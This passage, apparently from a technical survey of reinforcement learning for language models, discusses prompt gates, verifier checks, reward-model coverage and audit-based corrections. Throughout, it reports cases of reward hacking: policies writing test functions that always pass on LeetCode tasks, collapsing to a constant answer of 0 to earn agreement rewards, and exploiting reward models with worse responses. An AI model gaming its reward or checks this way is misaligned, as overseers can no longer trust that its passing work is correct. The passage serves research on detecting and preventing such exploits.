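For each prompt, developers write the correct answer in a form that the verifier can compare with a response. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for reinforcement learning of language models, collected mathematics problems whose answers were formulas, expressions and numbers, which are hard for a program to parse reliably. It therefore selected or rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, which produced a set of 17,000 prompts. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language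 model changed the question to ask for $a+b+c$.

Rewriting can introduce errors. If the original answer is $(1+\sqrt{5})/2$, the new answer is $1+5+2=8$. A policy that wrongly gets $2+\sqrt{5}$ will compute $2+5+1$, which is also 8, and the verifier will accept it. The original answer also equals $(2+\sqrt{20})/4$, which gives 26, so the verifier will reject a correct solution in that form unless the new question asks for the simplest form.

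**Checking that the verifier can judge each problem.** The best test is to give the verifier some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong, and see whether it tells them apart. Published recipes often use a weaker test. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained an openly available model in eight stages. For reasoning and coding, they kept a problem only if a stronger model had produced at least one answer that the verifier accepted. This removes unsolvable problems and many with a wrong answer key. But a verifier that accepted every answer would also pass, so this test can't detect a test suite too weak to catch wrong programs.

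A verifier can also judge answers correctly without measuring the intended skill. Chang and colleagues wanted to train a model to search the web, but training on some questions would have rewarded it for remembering facts instead of looking them up. They therefore removed every question that the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts without tools, which was about a quarter of the questions.

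Developers **check that the verdict is repeatable** by running the verifier again on the same response, and they reject the prompt if the verdict changes. The check in *Survive or Collapse* runs each program twice, so a program that prints one of two outputs at random has a 50% chance of passing. With ten runs, the chance would fall to about 1 in 500. Sometimes developers can repair the verifier instead of rejecting the prompt. When a coding problem had more than 50 tests, Chang and colleagues fixed which 50 the verifier would use, so that the choice of tests couldn't change a program's score.

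This check is easy to confuse with a measurement of difficulty. Many recipes also select prompts by how often the current policy succeeds on them, to avoid groups with identical rewards. That success rate comes from a few samples, so it varies even if the policy and the verifier are stable. For web search, Chang and colleagues kept questions that the policy answered correctly one to three times out of eight. A question with a true success rate of 40% would meet this condition 58% of the time, but would meet it in three separate trials only 19% of the time.

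*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a published method that combined difficulty labels from several runs in this way. The selected set kept shrinking as runs were added, without stabilizing, and the labels did not show that the model was unable to solve the prompts. Developers testing the verifier should therefore keep the response fixed and repeat only the grading.

**The remaining prompts should be dropped or rewritten.** A rewritten prompt has to go through the earlier checks again, because the new wording may have a different answer. Some prompts cannot be fixed. *Act Wisely* (2026), a paper on models that work with images and tools, used a judge model to inspect each prompt before training and excluded those with corrupted images or severely ambiguous questions.

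Developers should record how many prompts of each kind they reject and why. Otherwise nobody will know that a gate has removed, for example, nearly every request for a proof. Users will still send such requests after training, and the rejected prompts are a ready-made sample for testing how the policy handles them.

### Self-play with and without a gate

The most direct test of a prompt gate comes from self-play, in which a language model writes its own training tasks. Nobody has checked these tasks in advance, so a gate has much to remove. In *Survive or Collapse*, a four-billion-parameter model acted as both a proposer, which wrote a Python program and an input, and a solver, which predicted what the program would print. An executor ran the program to get the true output. The gate admitted a task to the training pool only if the program ran without error and gave the same output when run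 twice. With the gate off, every task that the system could parse entered the pool.

The solver answered each task 16 times and earned one of two rewards. Under the executor reward, an answer scored 1 if it matched the true output and 0 otherwise. Under the agreement reward, an answer's score was the share of the 16 answers that matched it, whether or not they were right. The proposer earned more when the solver failed more often. The researchers counted failures against either the executor's output or the output the proposer claimed. GRPO updated both roles.

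They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language of 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to a single integer. The gate rejected expressions that failed on any of 25 test inputs, for instance by dividing by zero. The table gives the solver's accuracy on held-out tasks, which before training was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
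|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Executor | on | 71% | 61% |
| Executor | Agreement | on | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | on | 67% | 60% |
| Executor | Executor | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Executor | off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Executor | Agreement | off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. A solver trained without true outputs reached 67% with the gate, while one graded against true outputs fell below 1% without it. The models trained without a gate also got worse at working out a program's input from its output and at writing code.

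The results in the small language are less one-sided. Without the gate, solvers trained with the executor reward stayed near their starting accuracy, and only those trained with the agreement reward collapsed. The test had 150 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points. The rise from 53% to 60–63% with the gate is therefore modest evidence of learning, but the fall to 18% with the agreement reward and no gate is far too large to be due to chance.

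### Why the gate prevented collapse

The gate removed tasks that had no single correct answer. In Python, the ungated proposer began writing programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals or on side effects. Its reward probably encouraged this, since a solver can't reliably predict an output that changes from run to run. These programs filled the pool, and even the executor reward stopped being informative. In the small language, an expression can't have two values, so the executor reward stayed informative there without a gate.

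Under the agreement reward, the solver can earn full reward by always giving the same answer. Once all 16 answers match, every advantage is zero, so training does not push the solver out of that state. In Python without the gate, the difference between the solver's reward and its true accuracy reached nearly its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, meaning the solver earned almost full reward with almost no correct answers. With the gate on and the proposer using its own claims, the difference stayed near zero. This is likely because correct reasoning on a task with a clear answer leads separate attempts to the same answer, so agreement and correctness usually go together.

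One result fits this account less well. Without the gate, the solver trained on agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer used the executor's answers than when it used its own. *Survive or Collapse* explains that access to true outputs makes the proposer write cleaner programs, which bring the solver's answers into agreement faster. But the same proposer and solver reached 67% with the gate on, when every admitted program was clean by the same standard, so clean programs alone can't be the cause. The two ungated runs also ended in the same state, so the finding concerns only the speed of collapse.

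### How much leakage a gate can tolerate

The researchers then changed the gate so that it still admitted every valid task but also admitted each invalid one with probability $\varepsilon$. They tested seven values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, using the agreement reward and a proposer that relied on its own claims.

At a leak rate of 5%, the difference between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out Python tasks barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. Developers who watched only a broader average, which included easier and less closely related tasks, would have missed this collapse on the task they were training. At a leak rate of 40%, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below that only at a leak rate of 70%.

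The leak rate is the share of invalid tasks that the gate admits, not the share of invalid tasks in the resulting pool. If 80% of the proposer's tasks were invalid, a leak rate of 5% would admit 4 invalid tasks for every 20 valid ones, so one admitted task in six would be invalid. The tolerable leak rate therefore depends on how many of the proposed tasks are invalid, and a threshold from this experiment doesn't carry over to another set of prompts.

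A further run suggests that even a 5% leak rate may not be safe. The researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then raised the leak rate to 5%. By step 500, accuracy on held-out Python tasks was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that kept the strict gate. The loss was much larger than in the run that leaked at 5% from the start. A late change in the data may do more harm, or runs at this leak rate may vary a lot.

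With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool late in training, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the old ones. Letting in more invalid tasks, up to a leak rate of 20%, did not change the share of usable tasks, because most tasks failed a separate requirement that they suit the solver's current ability. *Survive or Collapse* recommends adding tasks from outside instead of relaxing the gate.

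This is only indirect evidence about learned reward models, because the experiment used a code executor and self-agreement, not a model trained on human preferences. Running a Python program shows almost exactly whether the task has a correct answer, but a reward model offers no comparable test. "Explain opportunity cost to a ten-year-old" is a clear request and causes no executor error, yet the reward model may misjudge the explanations. To decide which of these prompts to use, developers would need trusted labels on the policy's responses to each kind of prompt, and they could only estimate where the reward model becomes unreliable.

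Bad tasks also do more harm in self-play than in training on a fixed set of prompts, because the tasks that enter the pool influence what the proposer writes next.

### Gates for self-agreement and learned step scores

In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison with another self-made reward. They started with 500 mathematics problems and had a model generate more. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the model's majority answer to the problem and 0 otherwise. A filter kept a problem only if the majority answer's share of the responses fell between a lower and an upper bound. Other filters removed near-duplicates, problems that were too long or too short, and problems that mentioned pictures or graphs, which the model could not see.

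| Filters used | MATH-500 | ASDiv | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.6% | 84.6% | 46.4% |
| All filters | 52.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| No picture filter | 48.0% | 87.4% | 62.5% |
| No agreement filter | 11.6% | 1.5% | 10.2% |

The columns are mathematics tests, and the model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without the agreement filter, the reward kept rising while accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The model often reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. Because every attempt ended with 0, they all matched the majority.

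Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to hard problems, on which the model's answers scatter and the majority answer is unreliable. The lower bound removes those problems. The upper bound removes problems on which nearly all answers agree, including any that the model always answers with 0, so it could have stopped the collapse by itself. This is more plausible because their training algorithm compares each response with the whole batch, so a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage even when every response to that problem gives it. The experiment removed both bounds together, so it can't separate their effects. If the upper bound was mainly responsible, the filter worked more by limiting reinforcement of a response the policy had already learned than by excluding prompts the reward model couldn't judge.

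The picture filter is a prompt gate in the strict sense, because it removes questions that nobody could answer from the text. Without it, scores fell by 4.6 points on MATH-500 and 8.1 on TabMWP. Fang and colleagues also trained with the majority reward on an existing set of well-posed problems instead of generated ones. The model scored 49.8% on MATH-500, compared with 49.7% when it trained on the known answers. *Survive or Collapse* found something similar in Python, where a crude reward worked almost as well as a precise one once the tasks were sound.

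A gate can also switch between two rewards. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines a program that checks final answers with a process reward model, a trained model that scores each step of a solution. If a group contains both correct and wrong responses, training uses only the program's reward. If every response is wrong, the program can't rank them, so training compares them using the step scores. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. If every response is correct, neither reward has any effect.

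They also did runs without the gate, but only for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures below are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Training signal | Gate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, GRPO | – | 24.8% |
| Answer checker, Dr.GRPO | – | 26.6% |
| Step scores combined into one reward | no | 10.0% |
| Step scores combined into one reward | yes | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | no | 21.7% |
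| Separate credit for each step | yes | 27.8% |

Restoring the answer checker's authority made a large difference with either way of using the step scores. The improvement over training with the checker alone was much smaller, at 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr.GRPO. More than two-thirds of the gain over GRPO came from a single test.

VeriGate uses learned step scores on prompts that the policy always fails, which is nearly the opposite of restricting the learned reward to prompts on which it is accurate. Agrawal and colleagues found that the step scores tracked correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in its training set. The method works because it still relies on the answer checker wherever the checker can rank responses.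 The results therefore support a gate based on where the better reward, the checker, is informative, but they don't show that the step scores are reliable on the prompts where the gate uses them.

Training can reward bad reasoning even on prompts whose answers can be checked perfectly. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 2,000 responses from a mathematics model. A judge model found flawed reasoning in 26% of the responses with correct answers. The researchers used scores for individual reasoning steps to filter responses rather than prompts. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct-answer responses removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

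### Choosing prompts for a learned reward model

Chang and colleagues come closest to a prompt gate for an ordinary reward model. In the last stage of their recipe, they used an open reward model to improve answers to open-ended questions. They considered three public datasets as prompt sources and scored the preferred and rejected responses in each.

| Dataset | Original pairs | Pairs kept | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected |
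|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 |

Chang and colleagues then did trial training runs. With HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, and they concluded that the reward model could not reliably score responses to these prompts. They also excluded instruction-following prompts and prompts for tool-using agents, because the reward model could not determine whether a response met a complicated set of requirements. The final run used only the 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF.

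Their "validity filter" is narrower than this exclusion. It drops examples whose recorded responses are missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, and does not test the reward model's accuracy. Training on HH-RLHF without the filter noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. The reason is not obvious, since training used only the prompts, not the recorded responses. Perhaps a degenerate response often indicates a bad prompt.

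A gate built from existing data could admit the wrong prompts, because a wide gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses doesn't guarantee that training will work. In the table, HelpSteer3 has the widest gap, at 6.65 points, and HH-RLHF has the narrowest, at 4.18, yet training failed on HelpSteer3 and worked on HH-RLHF. Chang and colleagues discovered which prompts to exclude by training on them. Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, but the result fits the earlier finding that accuracy on recorded responses is a poor guide to accuracy on the policy's own.

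They describe these trials without giving numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The final stage raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on a test of difficult prompts, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These gains show that the chosen prompts were usable, but they don't show whether the excluded prompts would have done worse.

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance treated high rewards as a warning that responses could be exploiting the reward model, in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They added five million prompts to an original one million and found no improvement. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that the response was better. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, even though the references were either known solutions or the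 best of several samples. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the references and that the highest scores came with the most severe exploitation of the reward model.

Their method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusted for differences between subjects. The researchers trained on these together with the original million. They also began training with coding and mathematics, where program checks and known answers made the reward harder to exploit. Together, the two changes beat training on the original prompts alone by 1.1 points on one of their test sets, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

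Pre-PPO is easy to apply because it needs no new labels. However, a low score is weak evidence that the reward model can judge a prompt. The policy may be bad at the task, or it may be right and the reference wrong. The rule also discards prompts on which the policy has legitimately surpassed the reference. It usefully removes prompts where the scores already show exploitation, but the remaining prompts may still lie outside the covered region.

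### Current practice

*DAPO*, *Act Wisely* and the olympiad recipe describe their prompt rules but do not test the value of those rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes, without testing, how its developers selected nearly one million tasks for a large training run. They filtered a broader pool for quality and difficulty, and treated some measures of quality as specific to the model. A task was suspect if the model could answer it correctly without writing out any reasoning, or if they had seen the model exploit it. They also looked for tasks that appeared easy only because the question gave away the answer, and for impossible questions, which can encourage exploitation.

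When new exploits appeared during a run, Beam's developers removed the affected tasks. This is sensible, but it is not support control, because it happens only after the policy has found the flaw. Removing a task prevents further reward for the exploit on that task, but the policy may already have learned it, and similar tasks with the same flaw may still be in the pool. Before the next run, developers can search the whole pool for the flaw and add a test for it to the gate.

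## The case for widening the reward model's coverage instead

Dropping a flawed task from training, or denying reward to an unfamiliar response, leaves the reward model just as unreliable on such cases. The alternative is to collect labels on the cases that the reward model misjudges and retrain it.

Labels are worth most where the developer is least sure whether to exclude something, as the color example shows. "Blue" was worth 3 points, and "teal" was worth 6 if it was good and 1 if it wasn't. When "teal" had a 40% probability of being good, its expected value was also 3, so the choice was even. A developer who first pays someone to judge "teal" can keep it if it is good and use "blue" if it isn't, which raises the expected quality from 3 to 4.2 points. If "teal" has only a 10% probability of being good, the label raises the expected quality from 3 to just 3.3.

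### What a restriction gives up

A restricted policy may never learn good answers outside the covered region, and tasks that no verifier can judge get no training. The clearest evidence that restriction can hurt performance comes from Ono and colleagues, who found that Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization did much worse than unrestricted training on summarization with the two larger models.

Research on the limits of reinforcement learning might suggest that restricting it usually sacrifices little. *The Invisible Leash* found that training lost more solvable questions than it gained, and Wei and colleagues found that it mostly reorders options the starting model already favored. At the points in a response where training had changed the next-token probabilities most, 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices had already been among the starting model's top three. If training rarely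 reaches answers that the starting model almost never writes, a restriction can't rule many of them out. But after training on instruction following, the models' favorite first tokens on competition mathematics problems were ones that had average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4% in the two starting models.

These findings concern what the policy can produce (its support), not what the reward model can judge. Both studies used verifiers that could check answers throughout the tasks, so they can't show how much a policy loses under a restriction when it writes good answers that the reward model can't recognize.

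Wei and colleagues' work is more directly relevant to the tasks that a prompt gate leaves out. Under GRPO, a policy learns only from groups that contain both accepted and rejected responses. If the policy succeeds on a task 5% of the time, about 34% of groups of eight will contain a success. If training on other tasks cuts the success rate to 0.5%, only 4% will. The policy can still do the task, but has much less chance to learn from its successes.

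Wei and colleagues trained a model on instruction following and then on mathematics. When the second stage began, the model solved 33.6% of the test problems on some but not all of its 32 attempts and 65.6% on none. After 20 steps of mathematics training, it solved 47.7% on every attempt, 1.6% on some and 50.8% on none. Much of this change is success, but the model could now learn almost nothing from the half of the problems it never solved. In the reverse order, instruction-following training made the model worse at mathematics. A strong penalty for drifting from the reference policy largely prevented this, but it also gave the smallest gains in instruction following.

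Each of these configurations was run only once. None of them restricted the reward to a covered region, so narrowing is not unique to support control. If developers leave out a kind of task until they have a better reward model, narrowing may by then have made the policy harder to train on it. A response restriction could make this worse, because it actively lowers the probability of uncovered responses.

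### Conservative training and later exploitation

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the more serious charge that caution early in training increases exploitation later. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They did this with three values of $\beta$, the DPO coefficient that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and then trained each resulting policy further against the average score of three small reward models. The prompts were grade-school mathematics problems, and the reference check was whether the final answer was right.

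The measure of exploitation is the ratio of the reward to its starting value, minus the same ratio for accuracy. The total "damage" is the area under the curve of this difference wherever it is positive. It was 31.1 at the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

This is weak evidence. The difference was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition is the opposite of exploitation. At the lowest $\beta$ it fell to about −3 million, probably because a starting value near zero made one of the ratios extremely large, and the damage measure ignores all negative values. Three results would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the later stage was proportional to $\beta$ too, so the runs differed in more than their early training.

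The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's output less varied, which pushes it toward responses that the reward models judge inaccurately. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative policy's responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data. A proposition in the paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its proof in the appendix derives the reverse.

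Even if this result were solid, it would not count directly against support control, because DPO's coefficient limits distance from the starting policy, which does not necessarily keep the policy where the reward is accurate. The reward models here were trained on general chat preferences and then used to judge mathematics, so a prompt gate might have excluded the whole second stage.

### Searching for misjudged responses

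One way to widen coverage is to look for the reward model's mistakes before the policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide this search and so needs no list of suspected weaknesses.

REFORM starts from the 5% of preference pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, since earlier work suggested that these influence it most. For each pair, it tries to write a bad response that scores higher than the preferred one. The writer is a second language model trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to produce bad responses. At each step, this model proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses

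$$\arg\max_{a}\;\big[\,r(x, y_{<i}, a) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{bad}}(a \mid x, y_{<i})\,\big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $r$ is the reward model's score for the unfinished response including the token $a$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the text's fluency counts. The result should be a response that is still bad but that the reward model likes.

An opposite search uses a well-behaved model to write good responses that score badly. REFORM keeps only the new responses whose scores reverse the correct ranking. It pairs each bad response with the original preferred response and each good one with the original rejected response, adds these pairs to the old data, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

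Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. Another language model altered the test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, capitalizing harmful words or misspelling them. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the retrained reward models less than that of ordinary ones. Pathmanathan and Huang also report that retraining preserved accuracy on unaltered responses and the quality of policies trained with the new reward models.

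The labels are the weak point because nobody checks that a response from the badly trained model really is bad. If it is good, retraining introduces a new error into the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the responses the search finds, which would fix this but cost more. The search also explores only what two particular models are likely to write, so a policy under training may find other mistakes. Resistance to misspellings is only modest evidence that it won't.

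### Keeping up with the policy

The surest way to cover what the policy currently writes is to sample its responses and have people compare them, as the annotators did in the Atari experiments. Ackermann and colleagues consider this too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training, so they reuse the old comparisons. Their method gives each old pair a weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

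where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. The developers retrain the reward model with these weights, continue training the policy for a fixed number of updates, and repeat. In tests on summarization and chatbot answers, this produced better policies than standard training with PPO or DPO.

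Large weights can let a few pairs dominate the retraining, though, and even a small change per token can produce them. A policy that has become 5% more likely to write each token of a 200-token response is about 17,000 times as likely to write the whole response. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest possible weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so doubling the largest weight means four times as many pairs are needed for the same guarantee.

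Reweighting also can't add a judgment that nobody made. If none of the recorded pairs contains the policy's new exploit, there is nothing to give more weight to, even though in theory the method works for any response because the starting policy gives every response some probability. Reweighting is therefore most useful when the policy is moving toward responses that were rare in the data rather than absent from it.

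*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the old reward model to unlabeled responses sampled from the latest policy. In a test where the right behavior was to answer some requests and refuse others, the policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model. The unlabeled responses only show what the policy now writes, so information about their quality still has to come from the old labels.

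### Why more of the same feedback doesn't help

Finding exploits from the training record alone would take much less work, but Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding them this way. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers, A and B, and that only A is correct in one possible world and only B in another. If the same training runs in both worlds with the same random draws, the policy samples the same responses, gets the same verdicts and makes the same updates, so the two records are identical.

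The same argument, applied to a world in which both answers are correct, gives the earlier result that we can't tell from the record whether any accepted answers are wrong. Knowing that some are wrong doesn't help either, because any guess about which ones are wrong will be right in one world and mistaken in the other. An update that shifts probability from B to A discourages an exploit in the first world and a correct answer in the second. This applies to any penalty that depends only on the policy and the verifier, including a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

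The proof assumes no other knowledge of the task, but such knowledge can rule out one of the worlds. Rahman and colleagues' format rule did this by denying reward to solutions with an extra problem attached. Restricting responses can therefore succeed where monitoring the reward fails, but only if the restriction is based on knowledge of where the verifier goes wrong.

The digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, described earlier, shows how far the record can mislead. During reinforcement learning, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted responses that were wrong rose from 56% to 98%. All five repetitions and the runs from a different mixture of demonstrations showed the same pattern, with correctness in the latter falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

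### Correcting the policy with audits

The record doesn't show whether an accepted response is correct, so Moya and colleagues use audits to find out. They use the results to adjust the policy directly, without retraining the verifier.

Let $h$ be the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of wrong but accepted responses, as estimated from the audits. The obvious correction is to move the policy the opposite way. But correct and wrong responses share parameters, so this can also suppress correct ones. Projected audit correction therefore removes the part of $h$ that would change the overall acceptance rate. If $g$ is the direction that most increases acceptance, training subtracts a multiple of

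$$v = h - \frac{g^{\top}h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g$$

from each update. To a first approximation, this correction leaves the acceptance rate alone. Since the accepted responses are either correct or wrong, every point it takes from the wrong ones must go to the correct ones.

The table gives results on test prompts after 20 rounds.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
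| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The audits accounted for nearly all of the improvement. After five rounds, 85.0% of responses were correct with projection and 65.6% without it, but the version without projection ended slightly higher. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses reduced the average number of labels per run from 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by only two points.

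The theoretical guarantee holds only if the audits cover every kind of wrong response that the policy produces and the verifier accepts, and if the correction stays strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward. The experiment was also an easy test of the method, with one simple exploit and perfect labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tried an adapted version on a larger model and a harder task, after the original rule wrecked the policy within one step. Exploits made up about 25% of responses at the start. Late in training, their share had risen to 64.8% with projection and fallen to 15.2% without it. Each figure comes from a single run of a modified method, but the correction plausibly did worse here because it leaves the verifier's reward in place, so every GRPO step still reinforces the exploit and the correction has to keep undoing it.

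### Which responses to audit, and what to do with a caught exploit

Li, Wang and colleagues change the reward instead. They assume a weak verifier that scores every response and a strong verifier that developers can run on only some of the responses the weak one accepts. In one of their two tasks, the model solves LeetCode programming problems. The weak verifier will run a test function supplied in the response, so the model can pass by writing a test that always succeeds. The strong verifier runs the problem's real tests.

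An accepted response earns 3.5 and a rejected one 0.5. In an example group of eight responses, the weak verifier accepts two, both exploits, and the strong verifier catches both. The table shows the exploits' advantage for different values of the reward they are then given, with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Reward for a caught exploit | Advantage, undivided | Advantage, divided |
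|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no change) | +2.25 | +1.73 |
| 1.5 (partial reduction) | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 0.5 (same as a rejected response) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −2.25 | −1.73 |

Partially reducing an exploit's reward has no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantage. Treating the exploits as ordinary failures gives all eight responses the same reward, so the group drops out of the update and does nothing to counteract the reinforcement of exploits in groups that nobody audited. The reflected penalty exactly reverses the update by setting the exploit's reward as far below the rejected response's reward as it was originally above it.

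When a group also contains correct responses, giving exploits the ordinary failure score makes them less likely, because the correct responses score higher. The choice of penalty therefore matters most on prompts where the policy never produces a correct response.

The same arithmetic determines which groups to audit. In a group of $G$ responses with $k$ accepted, each accepted response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. With two accepted out of eight this is 1.73, and with six accepted it is 0.58. If all the accepted responses are exploits, their advantages add up to 3.46 in both groups. Reversing that total takes two audits in the first group and six in the second. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in increasing order of $k$ until they have checked a fixed share of all accepted responses.

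They took a four-billion-parameter model that exploited the tests in 24% of its responses and trained it for 40 steps with the reflected penalty and an audit budget of one-third of the accepted responses. In the last ten steps, exploits made up at most 0.2% of responses in each of three runs. When they audited groups in random order instead, exploits made up 36% to 52%, close to the 53% in a run with no audits. Auditing in order also needed about half as many checks, because fewer exploits meant fewer accepted responses to sample from.

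The penalty mattered as much as the order. In a version that audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted responses at each step, exploits ended at 0.04% with the reflected penalty and 46.4% with the ordinary failure score. With the ordinary score, even auditing every accepted response left exploits at between 1.4% and 21.1%, depending on the run.

Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted responses first works best while exploits are still concentrated in those groups. In the runs with the ordinary failure score, exploitation spread until over 80% of exploits were in groups where the weak verifier accepted at least 12 of 16 responses, which this rule audits last. The audit budget can also be too small. Checking one-tenth of accepted responses left exploits at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking one-fifth was enough.

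Random audits can work if developers increase the penalty to make up for the exploits the audits miss. On a second task, arithmetic puzzles, this cut exploitation to below 1%, but the model solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than with the ordered audits. A full audit came within about two points of the ordered audits, which used only 28% as many checks as the full audit. The loss from random audits therefore came from the noise of occasional very large penalties, so an audit scheme that is correct on average can still train a worse model.

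### Lag and cost

A strong reply from those who prefer to restrict training is that labels always cover responses from an earlier policy, whereas a restriction applies from the first step. In the experiment by Moya and colleagues, an entire run sampled just 320 responses, so a labeling team that returned its judgments after every thousand responses would have returned none before the run ended. Ackermann and colleagues say that even retraining on old labels after every update takes too much computation, so the policy always has some time to move beyond what the latest reward model can judge.

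The audits by Li, Wang and colleagues avoid this delay because a program makes the stronger check immediately. In both of their tasks, the program was practical to run on every response, as they acknowledge, so a developer could have used it as the reward. Nobody has yet shown that the method works when the stronger check is expensive. One of their LeetCode runs used 1,385 checks in 40 steps. If each had taken a person ten minutes, the checks would have taken about 230 hours for a short run on a small model.

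A stronger verifier can also have blind spots, and training will push the policy toward them, as it does with a weaker one. Widening coverage only delays the need to work out where the reward can be trusted.

Restriction needs labels too. Without them, developers can only assume that the reward model accurately judges responses resembling its training data, and that assumption failed on about a quarter of supported pairs in experiments by Dai and colleagues. Labels gathered before training stay relevant longer when a restriction keeps the policy near the labeled responses, which is a reason to combine restriction with wider coverage.

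### Widening the region between runs

Developers can restrict training to the reward model's coverage during a run and widen that coverage between runs. They would start by training only on the prompts and responses on which the reward model has passed a test, and save a sample of those they excluded. After the run, people or a stronger verifier would label the sample, and the developers would retrain the reward model on part of the sample and test it on the rest. The next run would include a new kind of response only if the reward model's accuracy on it reached a level set in advance.

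The saved sample has to include responses from early in the run, because if the restriction works, the policy soon stops producing uncovered responses, including good ones. Developers could also leave uncovered responses out of the update instead of giving them the lowest reward. Training would then not directly discourage these responses, so the policy would be more likely to still produce them when the reward model is ready to judge them. However, training would not directly discourage the exploits among them either.

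Developers can audit the covered region for remaining errors, starting with groups that have few accepted responses. They can use the resulting labels to correct the policy or to measure how often it exploits the reward, but they shouldn't use the same label for both, because a label that has influenced training no longer gives an independent measure of the result. Developers therefore need to keep some audited prompts entirely out of the training run.

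## The case that imperfect rewards are good enough

Restricting training to what the reward model can judge gives the policy less practice, and widening the reward model's coverage requires more labels. Neither may be worth doing if a policy learns nearly as well from a reward that is sometimes wrong. A single wrong reward changes the policy very little, and a run uses thousands of rewards. If the errors have no consistent direction, they mostly cancel out.

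### Why random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a verifier should give 1 to a correct response and 0 to a wrong one, but each verdict flips with probability $e$, whatever the prompt or response. A correct response then earns $1-e$ on average and a wrong one earns $e$, so the difference between them is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

With $e = 0.1$, correct responses still earn more on average, 0.9 compared with 0.1 for incorrect ones. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and it disappears at $e = 0.5$. No kind of mistake earns more than any other.

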